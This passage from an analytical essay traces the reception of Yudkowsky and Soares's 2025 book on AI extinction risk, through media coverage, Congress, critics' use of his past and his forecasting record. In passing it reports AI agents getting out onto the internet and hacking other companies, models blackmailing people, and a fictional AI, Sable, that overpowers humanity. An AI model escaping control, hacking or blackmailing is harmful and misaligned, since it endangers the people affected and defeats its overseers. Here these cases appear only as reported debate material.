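By December 2025, MIRI's list of media coverage also included NPR, CBS, The Ezra Klein Show, the YouTube presenter Hank Green and Making Sense, where Sam Harris had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2018 (MIRI, 2025). Soares was the guest on the Future of Life Institute's podcast and on The World Unpacked, from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Its host, Jon Bateman, used the endorsements to introduce Soares to a new audience, telling listeners they might be surprised by the range of prominent figures who thought him worth hearing.

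Yudkowsky was also less involved than Soares in MIRI's dealings with government. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI (2025) wrote that Soares, chief executive Malo Bourgon and its governance researchers had done most of the talking to policymakers and national security officials. Newspapers profiled Yudkowsky, but people were more likely to meet Soares in person.

The preorder drive worked, and the book ranked seventh in combined print and ebook nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction on the New York Times lists dated 5 October 2025. The New Yorker, The Guardian and Audible later named it among the best books of the year. Neither MIRI nor the publisher seems to have released a sales figure. The 10,000 preorders Soares mentioned were advice about how many the drive might need, not a count of sales.

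MIRI told donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income it brought in. Yudkowsky and his co-author had warned that they would probably never earn anything from it. MIRI judged the book's success by the attention it received, reporting millions of views for the interviews and saying that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. MIRI was asking for money when it made these claims, though it acknowledged in the same appeal that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. The appeal fell well short of its $6 million target, which included a matching grant of $1.6 million. MIRI reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all the matching funds.

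### Congress, a documentary and the anniversary

The book found admirers who agree on little else. Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, told his audience that everyone should get it. In October 2025 Whoopi Goldberg recommended it on The View, a daytime talk show with a very different audience. The film director Kathryn Bigelow was reading it, according to an interview in The Guardian that MIRI soon shared.

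In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it, complaining that the AI companies were not really focused on the problem it raised. He said the title told people everything. He referred to the book again in late February, when he announced that he was working on a bill to keep AI controllable. MIRI (2026) welcomed the bill but still thought only international coordination would be enough. According to Harvard Law School's notice for Soares's talk, the book was also cited in the House of Lords.

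Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders on the dangers of superintelligence. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the meeting, and a two-minute extract went viral on Twitter. This was a much more serious reception than the laughter at the White House briefing in 2023. However, neither Sherman nor Sanders had committed himself to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted.

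*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* was due in cinemas on 26 March, after screenings at the Sundance and SXSW festivals. The director, Daniel Roher, tries to work out whether AI will turn out well while he and his wife prepare for a baby, and Yudkowsky is one of many people he talks to. MIRI had no part in making the film, but it asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, host viewing parties or book whole cinemas. The effort resembled the book's preorder campaign, but it aimed to raise box-office takings instead of first-week sales. Earlier that month 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had released a video on the book's argument. Its accompanying post, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), mentions endorsements from Bernanke and the actor Mark Ruffalo.

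By then the book was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, and Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were scheduled. MIRI's communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode with Soares, starts from the idea that the public had moved on from the subject. The host said people had worried about extinction for a while and then started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. This could be true despite a bestseller and a viral video, since millions of people can watch an interview even if most of the country is paying attention to other things.

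Developments in AI did more to change this over the summer. On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They called the book an instant bestseller and cited Goldberg, Bannon, Bengio and Sherman's gesture in Congress as evidence of how widely people had praised it. They wrote that Anthropic's model Mythos had shown hacking ability on the level of a nation state by March. They also wrote that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had begun getting out onto the internet in May and had started hacking other companies in July. They marked the anniversary by giving away 1,000 ebooks, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

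By late 2026, AI company employees and chief executives were also calling for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that September on pacing the most advanced AI, and the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) noted in *P(doom)* that Altman and Musk had both said they wanted the same. The book campaign alone therefore cannot account for Yudkowsky's prominence at that point.

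Gioino (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares's warnings had reached a wider audience since September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon had posted that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. He had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares had suggested organising his colleagues instead of quitting. Soares said he was "super glad that he ignored my advice". In mid-September the news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) as one half of a debate, with the technology critic Paris Marx due to reply the next day.

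Fortune reported on a podcast in which Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. He also said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian datacentres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. VICE had put nuclear war in its headline when Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2023, while Fortune's headline was about Soares's retirement savings and its article mentioned the air strikes near the end.

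## How reviewers and critics used his earlier history

By the time the book came out, Yudkowsky had been writing about AI in public for more than 25 years, and some of his critics had read a lot of that writing. Lee Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, quoted Yudkowsky's 1998 declaration that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". Some reviewers used this history to decide how far to trust the book, while others thought it had no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

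### Schooling and fan fiction

In *AI Doomsayer*, a Wall Street Journal column from three weeks before the book came out, William Galston (2025) grouped Yudkowsky with other self-taught "scholars" who never attended high school or college. He complained that Yudkowsky writes as though nobody else were thinking about the dangers of AI, when Google researchers had recently published a long paper proposing ways to deal with those dangers.

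Readers can check that complaint against the book itself, without considering Yudkowsky's education. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's critical review in Asterisk magazine, notes that two chapters explain why he and his co-author think none of the current plans for making AI safe will work. Yudkowsky knew that other people had plans and thought those plans were hopeless, which is a different fault from ignorance. Reviewers who accepted his expertise did not always like the book. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* called both authors experts in their field but compared the book to a letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

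In The Spectator on 18 October 2025, James Ball named two people whom Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR had inspired. One was Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse. The other was an activist known as Ziz, whose followers, usually called the Zizians, face accusations over a string of murders and suicides. Ball didn't claim that Yudkowsky had any part in either case, and a great many other readers of the novel have harmed nobody.

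Ball made a stronger point when he traced the parables in the 2025 book to Yudkowsky's fan fiction, because readers can judge the parables for themselves. He thought they had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, was much harsher about Yudkowsky, but thought the best chapters were the three that tell a science fiction story about an AI called Sable.

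Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, also treated Yudkowsky's warnings as fan fiction but drew a different conclusion. He argued that the heads of AI companies now justify their work in language Yudkowsky helped to popularise, so everyone else is increasingly living inside Yudkowsky's stories. He called this a nightmare, and wrote that dismissing the authors would be a mistake.

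### The basilisk, religion and cults

In his New Statesman review of 28 October 2025, Watkins listed the investor Peter Thiel's early funding of MIRI, the joke about Roko's basilisk that brought Musk and Grimes together, and Altman's remark about the Nobel Peace Prize. He concluded that "the worst people in the world already admire this guy" and that the book was an attempt to "sane-wash" him for people who buy books at airports.

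Roko's basilisk is weak evidence against the 2025 book, because Yudkowsky didn't propose it and it describes a different danger. Roko's AI would punish people for failing to help build it, while the AI in the book would kill them without caring about them. The episode is some evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement under pressure, but Watkins used it only to show what sort of people found his ideas amusing.

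Comparisons with religion were more common. Stephen Marche, reviewing the book for the New York Times, likened it to a Scientology manual. Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, contrasted Marche's view with that of the physicist Max Tegmark, who called it "the most important book of the decade", and thought the truth was somewhere in between. Galston borrowed his comparison from the reporter Cade Metz, who had called a weekly Sequences reading group "almost like a Bible study".

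A belief can be true even if the people who hold it meet regularly to read about it. Yudkowsky had given Horgan much the same reply in 2016. But the comparison does weaken the evidence from how many people share the belief. If people in Berkeley worry about AI partly because their friends do, a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand people who reached the same view independently.

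Watkins went furthest with this approach. He interpreted everything Yudkowsky has written, including the 2025 book, as the work of a man who is afraid of death. That might explain why Yudkowsky chose the subject, but it doesn't help determine whether he is right. Watkins more or less admitted this: "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all."

### The forecasting record

Readers who can't follow the technical arguments still have to decide whom to trust, and a record of past forecasts helps them more than a degree does. The fullest case against relying on Yudkowsky's record is *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* by Ben Garfinkel, who takes the risk from AI very seriously. Garfinkel posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June 2022, after "death with dignity" had frightened people he knew of. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those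 of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage.

Garfinkel gave six examples. Three of them are forecasts with a date or a clear picture of how AI would develop.

| Year | What Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Powerful nanotechnology by 2010, which would cause human extinction by default | It did not arrive |
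| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team built no such AI |
| 2008 | A few people with little computing power would have a key insight and write an AI that rewrote itself and soon took over | Progress came from huge amounts of computing power and data |

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these cases and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also noted that the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end. He later conceded that he hadn't properly supported the post's central claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, even though Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time. He argued that plenty of young people write foolish essays, but very few start an organisation because they think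 a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade. The nanotechnology forecast also looks a lot like Yudkowsky's present one.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and keep listening. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim, they might treat it as 45% likely, and a factor of two rarely changes which research to fund.

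Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the difference was often far bigger than that. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. If the chance is below 50%, the same work matters in more than half of futures. A funder who took Yudkowsky's number on trust would value the work at least 5,000 times less than one who put the chance below 50%. Ngo made a good case for reading Yudkowsky, but Shah showed why adopting his probabilities can be harmful.

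Yudkowsky's earlier history does not refute an argument that readers can follow for themselves. A bad forecast from 1999 matters to his 2025 argument only if it still depends on the same mistake, and Collier thought that in one respect it does.

The book claims that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. That is easiest to believe if AI jumps from harmless to overwhelming so quickly that people can learn nothing useful from weaker systems. Yudkowsky used to predict such a jump, and Collier pointed out that he had expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. By September 2025, when she was writing, AI had already been in that range for a good while. Yet the book covers the idea of a sudden jump in only two sentences, in its introduction. Responding to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said his arguments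 didn't depend on such a jump, but Collier was not convinced.

Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky's conclusions had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he expected it to end up with alien values. In 2025 he and Soares argued that AI will have alien values because engineers grow it through training instead of writing it by hand. He has admitted that he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks, the kind of system this training produces. Collier complained that the admission had changed nothing else in his thinking.

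Collier uses Yudkowsky's past much better than Watkins used the basilisk, because Collier connects an old belief to a particular step in the new argument. This still doesn't settle whether the new argument is right. AI progress could speed up later even if it has been gradual so far, and Yudkowsky could have been wrong about how AI would be built but right about what happens once it is smarter than people.

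### How critics used the TIME essay

By 2025, critics could cite the TIME essay as part of Yudkowsky's history. Some had simplified it almost immediately. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, an article on the press coverage of 2023, replaces the essay's title with the line about destroying a rogue datacentre. It summarises the proposal as "data centers should be bombed" and does not mention an international agreement.

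Watkins told readers that the book contained "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". Yudkowsky had never proposed nuclear strikes on data centres, and he and Soares had kept the idea of using force. Ball pointed to the book's proposal that nuclear powers should track AI research closely and attack any country that continued it. He thought this had a good chance of starting a thermonuclear war, "saving AI the job".

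Critics can therefore fairly use the essay against Yudkowsky, unlike the basilisk, because he still holds the view they object to. Konstantinou raised a practical objection to that view. The book proposes a ban modelled on nuclear arms control, and inspectors can look for big datacentres much as they look for enriched uranium. But AI keeps getting more efficient, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous AI might one day fit in a building that nobody would think to inspect. Someone who was nearly certain of extinction could then justify almost any amount of surveillance.

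The TIME essay proposes a cap on computing power that would fall over time, which partly addresses the efficiency problem. Collier reports that under the book's strict cap, it would be illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That would deal with the problem for a while, but it would also subject many more people to inspection, which is what worried Konstantinou.

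### Reviewers who argued with the book

The journalist Kelsey Piper knows Yudkowsky and likes him, but her article in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, begins by treating whether the book is correct as the only question that matters. She accepted that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and compared human plans to contain one to five-year-olds organising a raid on the cookies. She was as unsure after reading the book as before about whether engineers could make a superintelligence want what people want.

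She mainly objected that the book relied on two barely defended assumptions. One was that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions but has no long-term goals of its own. The other was that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She called it the most frustrating book she had read in several years, but still concluded that no company should be allowed to build a superintelligence.

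Jakub Kraus's Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), opened with "death with dignity", but only to introduce Yudkowsky's pessimism. Kraus then asked how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what would happen before anyone built one. He used Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, to show how much Yudkowsky and Soares had assumed. Sable can solve the then-unsolved Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country meaningfully regulates AI. Kraus thought Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence was premature, but that it was also too early for sceptics to declare victory.

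The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, were less charitable in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and had then claimed that their theory fitted the new evidence all along. The book's online supplement gives examples of AI behaving in alien ways, such as models blackmailing people and Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his colleagues replied that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour.

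Barnett and his colleagues also criticised the supplement's answer to people who expect AI to improve slowly. The supplement compares slow AI progress to raising dragons, which will roast you once they are grown, however long that takes. They objected that nobody has any evidence about dragons, whereas companies have plenty of experience of making AI more controllable from one version to the next. S.K., a LessWrong user who reposted the essay with comments, answered that some chatbots' fixation on spirals is hard to explain as a human trait. Barnett and his colleagues have a commercial interest in the outcome, and they begin their essay by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

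*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes from a reader with a background in social science and national security who had thought the danger far-fetched and suspiciously convenient for AI companies. The reviewer ended up unsure. The book's authors seemed sincere and were proposing something that would cost technology companies money, which made them "much more convincing". The reviewer was less impressed by the proposed treaty, because the authors never mentioned the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

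### The opinion essays of autumn 2026

A year later, several critics turned from the book to the people around its author. Eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ian Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), in which he argued that to judge a warning like Coxon's, you need to understand who is giving it. In his opinion, the loudest warnings come from a 25-year-old internet subculture whose members now staff the AI laboratories, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them.

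Duncan described a ceremony in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall, with a choir of 28, and heard the organiser say he didn't think "we're gonna make it". He also mentioned the Zizians, a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, created the ceremony, and the Zizians, as a splinter sect, had left the movement. Both may be relevant to a judgment of the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, but not of his own actions.

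Faine Greenwood (2026) made the case through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. She asked readers to imagine that the government had ignored aviation experts and left drone safety to bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Her serious complaint was that AI safety researchers read the same websites and go to the same parties as the employees they are supposed to monitor, while the public worries about jobs, scams and data centres.

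That is a reasonable argument for more independent inspectors, whether or not AI could kill everyone. But it doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, because he wants governments to stop the companies from doing the work they most want to do, which is unlikely to help them.

SE Gyges (2026), in the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, argued that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for Yudkowsky's circle, and that these people shouldn't make policy. Gyges showed readers the passage about nuclear risk from the TIME essay and reminded them that its author wrote fan fiction. But Yudkowsky doesn't speak for the field, even if he may have founded it. Collier and Piper both say that many of its researchers think his views are extreme, and that he thinks most of their work is useless.

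Émile Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, based the argument more on ideas than on conduct. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which they believe drive the race to build superintelligence. Torres welcomed a New York Times profile that traced Dario Amodei's outlook partly to Yudkowsky. Torres knows these ideas firsthand, having once worked for Ray Kurzweil, but was also raising money for an institute to oppose them.

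### Whether his past causes the distrust

On 13 September 2026, someone asked an OpenAI employee known as roon why leading people in AI so rarely respond to Yudkowsky and Soares. In posts that Gyges reproduced, roon said that people didn't take them very seriously, and blamed their social circle and their "high horse". He then called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and "a good man". He said he took Yudkowsky's statements quite seriously, but had to suppress an "immune reaction" to do so.

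The reviews suggest that Yudkowsky's reputation seldom decided what people thought of the thesis, though it can put off even someone who admires his ideas. Konstantinou brought up his lack of degrees, the fan fiction, the TIME essay and the phrase "techno-cult leader", but still wanted readers to take the danger seriously. Ball thought Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind and OpenAI was a reason to hear him out, but rejected the book because he found its argument full of gaps. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected to "a daisy chain of thought experiments". When Anthropic employees gave similar warnings in September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence, an objection that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's biography.

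Soares is a useful comparison because he makes the same argument as Yudkowsky but never wrote a Harry Potter novel or banned discussion of Roko's basilisk. He was criticized less. Watkins said only that Soares had cut down Yudkowsky's wordiness, and Fortune wrote about Soares's retirement savings. But roon, who admired Yudkowsky, still said that Soares had looked at home among the "crazies" on Tucker Carlson's show.

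Coxon is a more telling comparison. He spent three years on the research that makes large models capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and gave up equity that was two months from vesting. According to Duncan, people viewed Coxon's resignation post more than 100 million times within a day, and more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten. Even so, Musk called the whole thing a psy-op, and within two days the Washington Post reported that Coxon had become a target for the right.

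Coxon had helped to build large AI models, while Yudkowsky, as Konstantinou noted, didn't do conventional AI research. Coxon still met hostility, so Yudkowsky's past can't be the only reason people reject these warnings. That past may still have made things harder for Coxon, since Duncan answered his letter with a history of Yudkowsky's movement.

Yudkowsky thinks the public is on his side. According to Piper, he believes that people hate AI and that asking for a ban is more popular than warning of extinction and then asking companies to accept voluntary audits. She cites a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. But Pew asked about AI, not Yudkowsky, and people can dislike AI without trusting him. To find out how much his reputation matters, researchers would have to show people the same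 argument and tell only half of them who wrote it.
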